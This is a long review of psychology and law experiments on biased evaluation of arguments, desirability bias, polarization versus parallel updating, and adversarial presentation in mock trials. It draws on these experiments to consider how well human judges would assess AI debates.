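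Even with these instructions, readers may need their beliefs to answer the question. One of the arguments Edwards and Smith used was that the death penalty should be abolished because it risks sentencing innocent people to death. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how the reader weighs that risk against any murders the penalty prevents, and the argument leaves out that comparison. A reader who thinks the penalty prevents many murders has good reason to find the inference weak. Most everyday arguments leave out premises like this, and people with different beliefs will fill them in differently.

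Some of the error seems avoidable. *Simple Logic Warnings Improve Climate Argumentation Across Prior Beliefs and Political Identities* reports that warnings about logic helped people with different beliefs and politics evaluate climate arguments. Researchers, including Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, have since run similar tests on model judges.

### From ratings to verdicts

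Edwards and Smith call polarization a logical consequence of biased ratings, and Guess and Coppock (2020) describe a wider consensus that such biases push people further apart. But biased ratings imply polarization only if a rating measures how much an argument changes the reader's view, and Gerber and Green's example of the voter shows that it may not.

We can use the 2024 figures to estimate roughly how a judge might rank two opposing arguments, if we assume that a neutral reader would score both sides alike. Participants in these experiments were not asked for verdicts, however.

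Suppose a judge reads a good argument against the judge's preferred answer and a flawed argument for it. A judge one step from neutral on the belief scale shifts the gap between the two ratings by about 0.65 points towards the preferred side, but still rates the good argument higher. At two steps, the shift is 1.30 points, and the judge rates the good argument slightly above an appeal to authority but half a point below an inconsistent argument. At the end of the scale, the shift is 1.95 points, and the judge rates the good argument below both kinds of flawed argument.

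These results are averages across people, and each participant read only one side of each topic and saw no rebuttal. Deans-Browne and colleagues suspect that readers overlooked the contradictions in the inconsistent arguments. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to point them out, so a judge who agrees with an argument would hear objections they might never have looked for. But the judge might treat each objection as another argument they disagree with and search it for flaws too.

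## Experiments that separate belief, desire and group loyalty

The students who searched unwelcome arguments for flaws may have believed the conclusions were false. They may also have wanted them to be false, or known that agreeing would set them apart from their friends. A rating of argument strength looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A judge who is simply mistaken needs better evidence, which may not be enough for one who wants a particular answer.

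Belief, desire and group loyalty usually coincide, so to separate belief from desire, researchers have to find people who want one thing and expect another. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, found them before the 2016 US presidential election, when many of Donald Trump's supporters expected Hillary Clinton to win.

### Wanting one winner and expecting another

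The researchers recruited 900 Americans online. Participants named the candidate they wanted to win, then set a slider between the two names to show who they expected to win and how confidently. Half of the sample wanted one candidate to win but expected the other to. Of the 811 people who remained after planned exclusions, 314 wanted Trump but expected Clinton, and 91 wanted Clinton but expected Trump.

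Everyone then read a short passage about national polls, with a bar chart. Within each group, those who expected Clinton to win and those who expected Trump to win, a random half read that the polls pointed to Clinton and the other half read that they pointed to Trump. The real polls were close enough to make either version believable. Participants then set the slider again, and the researchers measured how far it had moved towards the candidate who led in the passage they had read.

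Participants changed their beliefs more when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not they had expected that candidate to win. Among people who expected their candidate to lose, those who read that their candidate was ahead changed their beliefs the most of any group, and those who read that their candidate was behind changed them the least.

In the full sample, people moved less towards polls that agreed with their expectations than towards polls that did not, which is the opposite of what confirmation bias predicts. Tappin and colleagues suspected that the slider caused this, because many participants had started near one end and had little room to become more confident. They therefore looked separately at the 370 people who had started within 25 points of the middle. In this group expectations made almost no difference. The median movement was 1.8 points when the polls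 agreed with expectations and 2.0 when they did not. Desire still mattered, with a median of 3.1 points for welcome polls and 0.7 for unwelcome ones.

As a further check, the researchers used the averages from the 189 least confident participants to generate 2,000 artificial scores. These again showed an effect of desire and almost none of expectation. The check adds little evidence, since the artificial scores contain no more information than the 189 real ones.

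The same participants also rated how informative polls are in general on a seven-point scale. *At the Intersection of Moral Psychology and Belief Formation* (Tappin, 2018) reports an average rating of 5.08 after participants saw polls that matched their expectations and 4.27 after they saw polls that did not. The gap between welcome and unwelcome polls was smaller, at 4.95 against 4.41. So prior beliefs clearly affected how people rated the evidence but had little detectable effect on how much it changed their beliefs, as can happen in Gerber and Green's model.

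Only 62 of the 811 people named a different winner the second time, so most of the desirability bias was small changes in confidence that would not have altered a verdict. But they had read one paragraph about polls, which is weak evidence compared with a debate.

### How firm the desirability bias is

Tappin and colleagues could randomise the polls but not what people wanted, so Trump's supporters and Clinton's supporters may also have had different reasons to trust a poll. Tappin later took a more cautious view of this work in his thesis, where he called the evidence that desires and political identities bias belief "relatively undiagnostic". He argued that reasoning should be called biased only if it departs from a well-specified standard of correct reasoning.

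Other experiments have given mixed results. Tappin and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Eil and Rao, which gave people news about themselves and also found a strong desirability bias but little confirmation bias. They also discuss an apparent counterexample, a study in which people who firmly believed in man-made climate change responded more to the bad news that warming would be faster than they had thought. Tappin and colleagues suggest that such people may welcome this news because it vindicates them. That is plausible, but desirability bias becomes very hard to refute if researchers infer what people wanted from how they responded. The election study avoided this problem by first asking people what they wanted.

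In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) counts three experiments in which people responded more to good news than to bad and five in which they did not. Most of these experiments gave people partly reliable signals and compared their responses to good and bad news. People respond too weakly to such signals in both cases, and Thaler thinks this general underreaction can hide a smaller effect of desire.

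### A message that should not change anyone's mind

Thaler's solution was to send messages from which an unbiased reader would learn nothing. For example, he told participants that the US murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama took office, and asked them for the rate in 2016. Participants gave the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was greater or less than their guess. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants had to say how likely it was that the message came from True News.

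Suppose someone guesses 50, having said that the answer has a one-half probability of being above 50 and a one-half probability of being below it. They then read that the answer is greater than 50. True News sends this message if the answer is above 50, and Fake News sends it if the answer is below 50. The message is equally probable from either source, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader's trust should not change. The same is true of a message that the answer is less than 50. The partisanship of the original guess does not matter, because the message is always relative to that guess. A person who merely clings to earlier beliefs, or who underreacts to all evidence, would also trust the two messages equally.

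Thaler ran the experiment in 2018 with 987 Americans who passed his attention checks. It covered nine political topics, including crime, climate change and gun laws. Participants trusted a message 9 percentage points more when it favoured their party's position. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell between trust in messages that favoured the participant's party and trust in those that didn't. A preregistered replication with new participants a year later gave the same main results.

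On the political topics, participants also trusted Fake News more than True News. Their first guesses tended to be wrong in the direction that suited them, so false messages often pointed further in that direction. When Thaler let half of the participants guess again, they were more likely to move away from the average guess than towards it, so the messages pushed people further apart even though they contained no information.

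The design depends on people reporting their guesses honestly. A Republican who privately expects a murder rate of 65 but types 55 to seem moderate can reasonably trust a message that the answer is greater than 55. Payment gave participants a reason to report honestly, and Thaler's checks suggest that misreported guesses do not explain the result.

Thaler models the bias as an extra signal in favour of the attractive answer, which people add to what they have learned. If trust in the two kinds of message is evenly spread around 50%, a 9-point gap corresponds to a small extra signal of about 1.2 to 1. The judge in the earlier example starts 70% sure of a false answer and hears evidence worth 4 to 1 against it. One extra signal of this size leaves the judge 41% sure instead of 37%, and the verdict is still right. But if the judge added a new one after every speech, about three would be enough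 to make the verdict wrong. The experiment does not show which of these happens in a long exchange.

Thaler inferred what people wanted from their party preference, so his political questions separate belief from motivation but not desire from group loyalty. He also asked participants how well they had done compared with others, a question where party should not matter, and found that they favoured flattering messages there too.

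### Party endorsements and assigned sides

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, looked for motivated reasoning with more realistic information. Their test relies on the fact that a Bayesian reaches the same belief whatever order the evidence comes in. An endorsement from a person's own party might reasonably change how they interpret an argument, but once they have seen both, it shouldn't matter which came first. If the endorsement instead makes them want to defend their party's position, it should distort their reading of any argument that follows, and so have a larger total effect when it comes first.

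In their first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six recent state ballot measures, such as a 2024 proposal for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each measure had real supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully list two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, or the reverse. Participants also read a short argument for or against the measure, and the researchers randomised whether it came before or after the endorsements.

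Participants showed several familiar signs of partisanship. They rated arguments that agreed with their first opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. An endorsement from their own party rather than the other party raised their stated chance of voting for the measure by about 12 points, while a favourable rather than an unfavourable argument raised it by 5.5. But the endorsement did not have a larger effect when it came first. Its estimated effect was slightly smaller in that case, and the data rule out an increase of much more than one point. Memory tests did not show that participants better remembered the arguments that suited their party.

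The second study, also with 1,500 people, replaced the endorsements with an assignment to write an argument for or against each measure. The most persuasive entries could win a bonus. Some participants learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the measure, and others learned it afterwards. Those assigned to argue in favour ended up more supportive than those assigned to argue against, by about 7 points when they learned their side after reading and by nearly 12 points when they learned it before.

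Random assignment means the two sides held similar beliefs on average before they knew their roles, so different priors do not explain this result. About half of the extra gap appeared while participants were still reading, which suggests they gave more weight to material they could use. But that analysis was not preregistered, and the memory tests again found no clear effect.

The order test can miss some motivated reasoning. A person who learns of an endorsement late might then go back over the arguments in memory and discount the inconvenient ones, which could produce the same final belief in either order. Little and Nunnari think this later discounting is probably incomplete, because people do not remember what they never paid attention to.

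A debate judge is supposed to evaluate arguments, not make them, so the role is closer to the one in the first study. But a judge who has to announce a provisional verdict and defend it is partly an advocate. These results suggest that it would be safer to ask judges for their reasons only after they have heard the whole debate.

### Group loyalty and numerical skill

Identity-protective cognition could be strong even in people who care about the truth. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) point out in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that one person's mistaken belief about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but disagreeing with friends and colleagues about it can lose that person trust, standing and even work. Ordinary people therefore have more to gain from fitting in than from being right, and on this account clever people will use their intelligence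 to fit in.

An earlier experiment by Kahan and other colleagues, *They Saw a Protest* (2012), tested whether loyalty affects what people see. Everyone watched the same film of a demonstration. Half believed it showed opponents of abortion outside an abortion clinic, and half believed it showed opponents of the US military's ban on openly gay soldiers outside a campus recruitment office. Viewers with different cultural values disagreed sharply about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened passers-by, and the disagreement depended on which cause they thought the protest was for.

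The 2017 study tested the claim about cleverness. Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented experiment on a skin cream, and asked whether patients who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse. For example, a table might show that 200 treated patients improved and 100 got worse, while 90 untreated patients improved and 10 got worse. A hasty reader would see that 200 is the largest number and conclude that the cream works, but only two thirds of the treated patients improved, compared with nine tenths of the untreated ones. The researchers chose their numbers so that the usual shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

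Other participants saw the same numbers presented as a study of whether crime fell or rose in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. Swapping the column headings made the correct answer suit either liberals or conservatives. Everyone also took a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers.

Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer. Among those in roughly the top tenth for numeracy, 75% answered the skin cream version correctly, and politics made no meaningful difference. Only 57% of this group answered the gun version correctly. The researchers estimated that highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. For people with low numeracy, the gap was 25 points. Numeracy seemed to help mainly when the hasty answer conflicted with participants' politics.

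The evidence of partisan bias here is much stronger than the evidence that numeracy makes it worse. The difference between the two gaps is 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could be quite small.

Later studies have mostly failed to find the motivated numeracy effect. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning in general but no greater bias among more numerate people. In emails published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that their sample was smaller than his and had a different range of numeracy and ideology. This was a fair criticism of calling the study a failed replication, but *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists four further papers that did not find such effects. Two of them are *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, in which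 Connor, Sullivan and colleagues ran a modified version of the experiment, and *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021).

The most direct answer to Kahan's objection came from Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They took the earlier complaints about replications into account and found no association in a large probability sample of Americans. Someone recruiting judges for debates about statistics therefore has little reason to fear that numerate people will be more partisan, and such judges are more likely to understand the evidence.

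### Loyalty or different prior beliefs

Prior beliefs could explain the remaining partisan gap without group loyalty. Liberals and conservatives already disagree about whether gun bans work before they look at a table about them. Suppose a liberal glances at the table and gets the impression that the ban increased crime. This surprises her, so she checks the percentages and finds her mistake. A conservative gets the same impression, is not surprised and stops there. Both sensibly treat surprising results as a sign of error, and neither needs to care what their friends think. The gap could even be larger among numerate people, since only they can find the mistake when they check.

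The protest film has the same problem. A viewer who already thinks that anti-abortion protesters often intimidate people has some reason to interpret an ambiguous movement as a threat.

One way to address this is to measure people's prior beliefs about the exact claim as well as their politics. Tappin's thesis reports five studies along these lines, with more than 5,000 participants. Instead of numeracy, the studies measured analytic thinking, using problems that have a tempting wrong answer. Analytic thinkers relied more on their prior beliefs when judging whether political information was valid, but they did not rely more on their political identity itself. They also followed Bayes' rule more closely than others when revising their beliefs, whether or not the information suited their side.

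Statistical controls of this kind are imperfect because beliefs and party are correlated and surveys measure both with some error. Studying people who disagree with their own group about a fact would be more convincing, as the election study did with supporters who expected to lose. If conservatives who think gun bans reduce crime still resisted evidence for that view, their prior belief could not explain the resistance. Researchers could also randomly link a new claim to a group before anyone has an opinion about it, as Little and Nunnari did.

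Little and Nunnari's result seems to conflict with Thaler's, since both designs remove the effect of prior beliefs but only Thaler found a party bias. The difference may come from the topics. Thaler asked about crime, guns and racial discrimination, while Little and Nunnari needed obscure measures that both parties could plausibly support. Kahan and colleagues say that very few factual questions become symbols of group membership. If topic does explain the difference, party loyalty would be a serious problem in a debate about gun control but hardly a problem in one about ranked-choice voting.

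### Evidence, payment and the messenger

A judge who leans towards an answer only because of a prior belief should respond to better evidence. The less confident participants in the election study gave polls that contradicted their expectations about as much weight as polls that matched them. Such a judge is already trying to be right, so paying for accuracy should not help much, except by encouraging more careful reading. A different messenger should help only if the judge has reason to think the new one is more reliable.

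Bias from desire is harder to correct with money. Thaler's participants could improve their chance of a $10 bonus by judging the messages accurately, and they knew they would see the right answers at the end, but they still favoured welcome news. Because he offered everyone this incentive, the experiment cannot show whether the bias would have been larger without it, and a bigger prize might have worked better. If desire acts like a small extra signal, strong evidence should still outweigh it. A new messenger would not change what the judge hopes for, so choosing judges who have no stake in the answer is probably simpler.

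If group loyalty drives people's judgments, who makes an argument should matter most. When accepting an argument feels like siding with opponents, hearing it from a member of one's own group should make it easier to accept. The 12-point effect of endorsements is consistent with this, but people may simply have treated their party's support as useful information. However, *Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media* describes an experiment in which partisans read a news excerpt attributed to CNN, to Fox News or to nobody, and did not judge its accuracy blindly by the source.

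Kahan's account also implies that payment and privacy should reduce partisan bias, since payment makes errors costly and privacy hides disloyalty from the group. Thaler's participants were paid for accuracy and answered online with no fellow partisans watching, but they still favoured their party. This is some evidence against the idea that people mainly fear what their group will think. The participants may have carried the habit over from public life, or just wanted their side to be right.

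## Experiments on belief change after reading both sides

Thaler's participants moved further apart after reading messages that contained no information. For debate, it matters more whether people also move apart after hearing real arguments for both answers. The 1979 death penalty experiment reported that they do, but later, larger experiments have mostly found that people on opposite sides move in the same direction.

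### The 1979 death penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, proposed that people with strong opinions take confirming evidence at face value and examine contrary evidence critically. To test this, they picked 48 students with strong and consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against, from a class survey of 151 Stanford undergraduates (described in Guess and Coppock, 2020, *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*).

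Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared states with and without the penalty. Lord and colleagues varied which method went with which result, so a general preference for one method could not explain a preference for one conclusion.

The students first saw only a study's result and reported how much it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about its methods and criticisms of it, and rated how well the researchers had conducted it and how convincing it was. After writing a short explanation, they again reported any change in their views. They repeated these steps for the other study.

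Supporters of the death penalty rated how well each study had been conducted, giving an average of 1.5 to the study that found a deterrent effect and −1.6 to the other. Opponents gave averages of −2.1 and −0.3, respectively. Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern.

By the end, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it. When students had seen only a study's result but not the details, however, both groups reported moving towards that result. Opponents, for example, reported moving 0.4 points in favour after seeing the result that showed deterrence, but 0.9 points against after reading the details and criticisms of the same study. The criticisms may have given them a reason to dismiss the study.

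### Why self-reported change can mislead

Students have to remember their earlier opinion and compare it with their current one to report a change of view accurately. Some may instead have used the question to say which side they were on.

Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 50 supporters and 68 opponents. Participants' ratings of the two studies closely matched the original ones, and supporters again reported becoming more favourable, by 2.6 points, and opponents more opposed, by 3.1. But when the researchers compared the opinions people gave before and after the reading, they found no polarization. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured change this way has found it. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) did observe polarization, but in the changes that people reported.

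Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, note that researchers studying polarization can confuse two kinds of change. Someone may go from a moderate view to an extreme one, or from no view to a moderate one, which is closer to forming an opinion than to polarizing. They found that the first kind happens after people read mixed evidence, but not often.

Comparing answers before and after reading is better than asking people about change, but without a comparison group it could miss real polarization. People who give an unusually strong answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time. Bardolph and Coulson (2018), in *The Role of Affective Involvement and Knowledge in Processing Mixed Evidence*, asked 141 students about animal testing and the death penalty, then gave each student three arguments on each side of one of these issues. The students' answers drifted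 towards the middle of the scale even on the issue they had read nothing about. One student's support for animal testing fell from 3.59 to 2.97 on a scale from −5 to 5.

After correcting for the drift, Bardolph and Coulson found that argument quality and the bias in a student's ratings both predicted how the student's attitude changed, with quality the slightly better predictor. The link with bias is hard to interpret, because a student persuaded by one side would also tend to rate that side's arguments highly.

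Random assignment deals with both problems. Suppose supporters overstate their movement in favour by 2 points, whatever they read. Those who read favourable evidence move up by 1 point but report a rise of 3, while those who read unfavourable evidence move down by 1 point but report a rise of 1. Taken alone, the second group seems to have moved the wrong way. But its reported change is 2 points below the first group's, which is the true difference, because both groups overstate by the same amount. Guess and Coppock found that their main results held under either way of measuring change when they compared people randomly assigned different evidence. They therefore consider the missing comparison group the main flaw in the 1979 design.

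### Giving people different evidence at random

In their version of the death penalty experiment, Guess and Coppock gave each person two reports. Each report either found that the death penalty reduced or increased crime or was inconclusive. Each of six groups received a different combination. According to *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, 686 people took part, including 287 supporters and 395 opponents.

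They also ran two experiments on other issues. One, run in June 2016, days after a mass shooting in Orlando, used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. Some of them saw graphs linking strict gun laws to either less or more gun violence. In the other experiment, 1,169 people watched either two videos about the minimum wage or two videos unrelated to the debate over raising it. The table gives the estimated effects on people who initially supported or opposed each policy.

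| Outcome | Evidence | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for stricter gun laws (percentage points) | In favour | +1 | +2 |
| | Against | −7 | −3 |
| Preferred minimum wage | Two videos in favour | +$1.40 | +$0.60 |
| | Two videos against | −$1.70 | −$0.70 |
| Support for the death penalty (7-point scale) | Each report in favour | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| | Each report against | −0.33 | −0.04 |
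| Belief that the death penalty reduces crime (7-point scale) | Each report in favour | +0.12 | +0.31 |
| | Each report against | −0.36 | −0.20 |

The figures for gun laws compare people who saw a graph with people who saw none. In the other two experiments, the comparison group received one item on each side.

Every effect in the table is in the direction of the evidence, although several are too small to distinguish from zero. Across outcomes and groups in the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates had the expected sign. Guess and Coppock separately examined people with the most extreme initial attitudes and members of each party, and found no sign that evidence moved them in the opposite direction. These results are averages, so they cannot rule out that a few individuals reacted against what they read.

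Changing someone's belief about deterrence did not always change their view of the death penalty. Going from two reports against to two in favour would raise belief in deterrence by about one point among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. It would raise support for the death penalty by 0.68 points among supporters but only 0.23 among opponents. An opponent may accept that executions deter murder and still consider them wrong. The results on belief are more relevant to a debate about a factual question.

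A debate judge receives mixed evidence, so the most useful comparison is between people who read one report on each side and people who read two inconclusive ones. The mixed reports raised belief in deterrence by about 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents, whereas polarization would have raised it among supporters and lowered it among opponents. Similarly, compared with the unrelated videos, one video on each side raised the preferred minimum wage by about $0.49 among supporters and $0.60 among opponents, perhaps partly because the videos mentioned specific amounts.

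In one contrary result, people who watched the two videos with older presenters, one arguing each side, ended up with more widely spread opinions than people who watched the unrelated videos. Guess and Coppock note that opinions can also spread out when everyone moves in the same direction but some move further than others.

### How parallel the movement is

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) argues that parallel updating is the normal response to facts and arguments about policy. He estimates that an opinion article, advertisement or scientific summary typically shifts opinion by about five percentage points, and that a third to a half of this effect remains ten days later. He excludes messages about which groups support a policy, because these can move members of different parties in opposite directions.

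In one of Coppock's examples, he and two collaborators tested a newspaper article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator, in favour of a flat income tax. They gave it to some people in an online sample and some in a sample of policy professionals, and compared their views with those of people who had not read it. In the online sample, the article raised support for the tax by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats on a seven-point scale. In the professional sample, it raised support by 0.52 points among Republicans and 0.29 among Democrats.

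Coppock counts this as parallel movement because both parties moved towards the article's position. But in the online sample Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats, so the gap between them, initially a little over one point, grew by 0.6 points. John Sides, one of the book's critics, asks whether such a result shows parallel persuasion or motivated reasoning that prevents it. The difference in movement resembles the result of Hill's experiment, where people gave less weight to unwelcome signals.

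Other experiments do not show this discount. In the death penalty experiment, both groups changed their beliefs about deterrence more after each unwelcome report than after each welcome one. This may be because many participants started near one end of the scale, as in Tappin and colleagues' election study. The minimum wage videos affected each group about as much when they were unwelcome as when they were welcome. Together, these experiments are much better evidence against backlash than for equal movement.

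### The issues people care about most

Perhaps people defend only their most important beliefs, and few care deeply about the minimum wage. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, tested this by asking people to name a political issue they cared deeply about and state their position on it. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 then wrote arguments about that position. A supporter of universal healthcare, for example, might read that it would lead to long waits for non-urgent treatment.

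The first experiment had 1,782 usable participants. Velez and Liu randomly gave them four supporting arguments, four opposing arguments or two of each. They also told half of the participants to focus on whether each statement was true and the other half to consider what each statement meant to them given their existing beliefs, without worrying about accuracy.

People showed the usual resistance to opposing arguments, disparaging them in about 25% of their written responses, compared with 9% for supporting arguments. Yet reading mixed or opposing arguments did not strengthen their positions. In the group told not to worry about accuracy, people who read both sides ended up 0.88 points less certain, on a 100-point scale, than those who read only supporting arguments.

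This experiment could easily have missed polarization, because average certainty started at 97 out of 100. The second experiment used a longer scale of certainty and left a week between the first questions and the arguments, and 1,313 people completed both parts. Among people told to be accurate, those who read both sides scored 0.18 points lower on a nine-point scale than those who read only supporting arguments. Velez and Liu attribute this difference to people becoming less certain after reading both sides, not to people becoming more certain after reading only supporting arguments. However, most people still started near the top of the scale, and some of their scores would have fallen whatever they read.

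The third experiment used a full paragraph of strongly worded but civil disagreement. People who read it held their position 0.51 points less strongly on a seven-point scale than people who read an unrelated text. The effect was larger among people who knew more about politics, whereas Taber and Lodge had found the most bias in this group.

Velez and Liu did find some polarization in a fourth experiment, with 2,017 people, when the model wrote hostile arguments. A supporter of free public college, for instance, read that it was time to stop expecting handouts. The researchers replaced the old scales with two that left more room for an increase. One measured willingness to defend the position in situations such as a public interview, and the other willingness to make sacrifices for it. Hostile arguments raised scores by 0.19 points on the first scale and 0.18 on the second.

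The fifth experiment compared hostile and civil arguments on the same scales. Hostile arguments again increased willingness to bear costs, by 0.20 points, but not willingness to defend the position. Civil arguments reduced willingness to defend it by 0.22 points. Hostility may not have made anyone more certain, since an insulted person may want to fight harder for a belief without finding it any more probable. Only the first two experiments gave people arguments on both sides, and none tested a hostile debate. Still, forbidding debaters from insulting people who hold the judge's view would have little downside.

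### The critics of parallel persuasion

In 2023 Coppock invited five political scientists (Diana Mutz, John Sides, Eunji Kim, Andrew Little and Jamie Druckman) to discuss his book in writing. He published the exchange as *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), without adding a reply.

Sides objected that survey experiments make people read information they might otherwise avoid. Outside surveys, the views of Republicans and Democrats have moved apart on many issues, and field experiments tend to find smaller effects. In a 2019 draft of his book, Coppock makes a related point about Taber and Lodge's evidence of polarization. The students who provided that evidence chose which arguments to read, so they may have become more extreme because the arguments they chose persuaded them. This self-selection matters less for debate, because a judge has to hear both sides.

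Sides and Kim also pointed out that real political messages often show which groups support which positions. AI debaters do not belong to a party, but they could still mention that one party supports an answer.

Mutz recalled older studies in which longer messages persuaded people more even when they added nothing new, so a reader can move towards an argument without learning much from it. The materials in these experiments were also fairly short, and nobody replied to them. A judge who follows several rounds of rebuttal has more information, but also more chances to find a reason to dismiss what one side says.

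Little asked how long the effects last. In the flat tax experiment, the effect on the policy professionals had fallen by more than half after ten days. This decay is a serious problem for anyone trying to change public opinion, but less of one for a judge who gives a verdict as soon as the debate ends.

Mutz mainly asked how people could ever agree if their beliefs all move in parallel. Little and Druckman added that the lack of backlash does not show that people reason without bias. Little thinks that motivated reasoning usually weakens the effect of information without reversing it. A small example helps with both points and shows how people can rate evidence so differently while changing their beliefs in the same direction.

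### How biased ratings and parallel updating fit together

Suppose two judges consider a false answer. The first gives it a 0.8 probability of being true, and the second 0.2. Both believe that any study has a two-thirds chance of being sound, that a sound study reaches the correct conclusion, and that an unsound study is equally likely to reach either conclusion. By Bayes' rule, each study then multiplies the odds of its conclusion by 5.

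Each advocate presents one study. The studies cancel out, so neither judge's belief changes. But the first judge gives the study that supports the answer a 64% chance of being sound and the opposing study 16%, and the second judge does the reverse. Their ratings look like those in the 1979 experiment, even though neither judge has treated the evidence unfairly. Each doubts one study for the same kind of reason as the manager in Gerber and Green's example.

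The honest advocate then presents a second study against the answer. The total evidence is now 5 to 1 against it, so both judges divide their odds by five. The first judge's probability falls from 0.80 to 0.44, and the second's falls from 0.20 to 0.05. Only the first crosses 0.5 and changes verdict. The judges still disagree about the evidence, since the first gives each opposing study a 44% chance of being sound and the second gives each a 76% chance.

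This partly answers Mutz's question. The judges' log-odds are as far apart as before, but they now give the same verdict, which is all that a debate requires. With weaker evidence, at a likelihood ratio of only 2 to 1, they would have ended at 0.67 and 0.11 and still disagreed. On questions of policy, people may also disagree because their values differ, as Druckman and Little pointed out, and then they may still disagree however much factual evidence they see.

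Now suppose both judges give unwelcome evidence half its proper log-weight. After one study on each side, their confidence in the false answer moves apart, to 0.90 and 0.10. When the honest advocate adds another study, the first judge only returns to the starting value of 0.80, despite having heard strong evidence against the false answer, while the second falls to 0.02. An experimenter who compared only beliefs before and after the debate would find no backlash, but the first judge would still give the wrong verdict.

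This bias is hard to detect in one-sided experiments from the direction of movement alone. If the half-weight judge hears only one study against the answer, the judge's confidence still moves with the evidence, falling from 0.80 to 0.64. In a more extreme example from Coppock's draft, climate sceptics start out 1% sure that climate change is real. They think a report of warming is almost as likely if climate change is a hoax as if it is real, so reading one raises their confidence only to 1.01%.

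Evenly matched evidence gives a clearer test, because it should drive judges apart if they give half weight to evidence against their own view. The closest example is Guess and Coppock's comparison of mixed with inconclusive reports, where supporters and opponents moved together. But each of the six groups had only 102 to 121 people, so the margin of error doesn't rule out the two sides having moved apart by as much as 0.4 points on the seven-point scale.

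## Evidence from mock trials and real courts

*Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (Thibaut, Walker and Lind, 1972) comes close to testing whether debate protects a judge against bias. This experiment also used evenly matched evidence. The researchers led some participants to expect that a defendant was guilty, then had either one speaker or two opposing speakers read out the same facts.

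They wanted to test a claim by the American legal scholar Lon Fuller, whom Freedman (1998) quotes at length in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*. Fuller thought that anyone hearing a case soon attaches a familiar label to it and then pays less attention to whatever contradicts the label. He attributed this to the listener's need for a working theory to tell which evidence is relevant, not to prejudice or laziness. He thought only argument from two opposing sides effectively counteracts the tendency.

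### The tavern brawl experiment

Panels of college students had to decide whether a man who had used force against an attacker in a tavern had acted in lawful self-defence. According to Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, the researchers wrote 50 short statements of fact, 25 suggesting that the force was justified and 25 that it was not. Diamond and Zeisel explain in *Procedural Justice* that the researchers read half of the participants a series of other cases, most of which involved unlawful action, to create an expectation of guilt.

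Participants only listened while students read out 50 statements. In the adversarial version, two students sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", and each read the 25 statements that helped their side. In the other version, one student read all 50, still grouped by which side they helped.

Among participants who did not expect guilt, verdicts did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the two versions. Among those who did expect it, significantly more found the defendant guilty when they heard a single speaker. The difference was largest partway through, when they had heard only the facts that pointed to guilt.

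Both versions contained the same facts and neither speaker rebutted anything, so the second speaker did not help by supplying new arguments. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners expect a partisan to be biased and discount what they hear, but are less critical of a speaker who seems balanced. This would explain why the difference was largest before the defence had spoken. Without rebuttal, the experiment did not test the main thing an opposing debater is supposed to contribute. It did not test consultancy either, because the single speaker presented both sides.

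The researchers also repeated their experiments in France, Germany and England, because people might favour the procedure they grew up with. In one of these studies, students in all three countries and the United States preferred adversarial presentation to the alternatives. Diamond and Zeisel found this result impressive in the countries that do not use an adversarial system, but people can prefer a procedure even if it gives wrong verdicts.

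### What the critics said

Damaska accepted the result but thought it answered a narrower question than the researchers claimed. The participants heard facts they could take as true, with no testimony or cross-examination, so the procedure was more like hearing closing speeches than evidence. Participants in both versions also only listened, whereas the judge in the judge-led trials of continental Europe questions the witnesses. Diamond and Zeisel add that the real systems differ less than the laboratory versions, because continental lawyers also oppose each other and can question witnesses after the judge.

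These objections are serious when the experiment is used to choose between legal systems, but they matter less for AI debate, where the judge mostly listens to or reads competing arguments. Damaska concluded that, in close cases, a summary of established facts by two sides counteracts an expectation of guilt better than a summary by one. AI debate would need to have roughly this effect.

Two of his other objections are harder to dismiss. First, the researchers had no independent standard for whether the force was lawful, so the participants who followed their expectation might have been right. Second, a procedure that reduces guilty verdicts will prevent some false convictions, but it may also acquit more guilty people.

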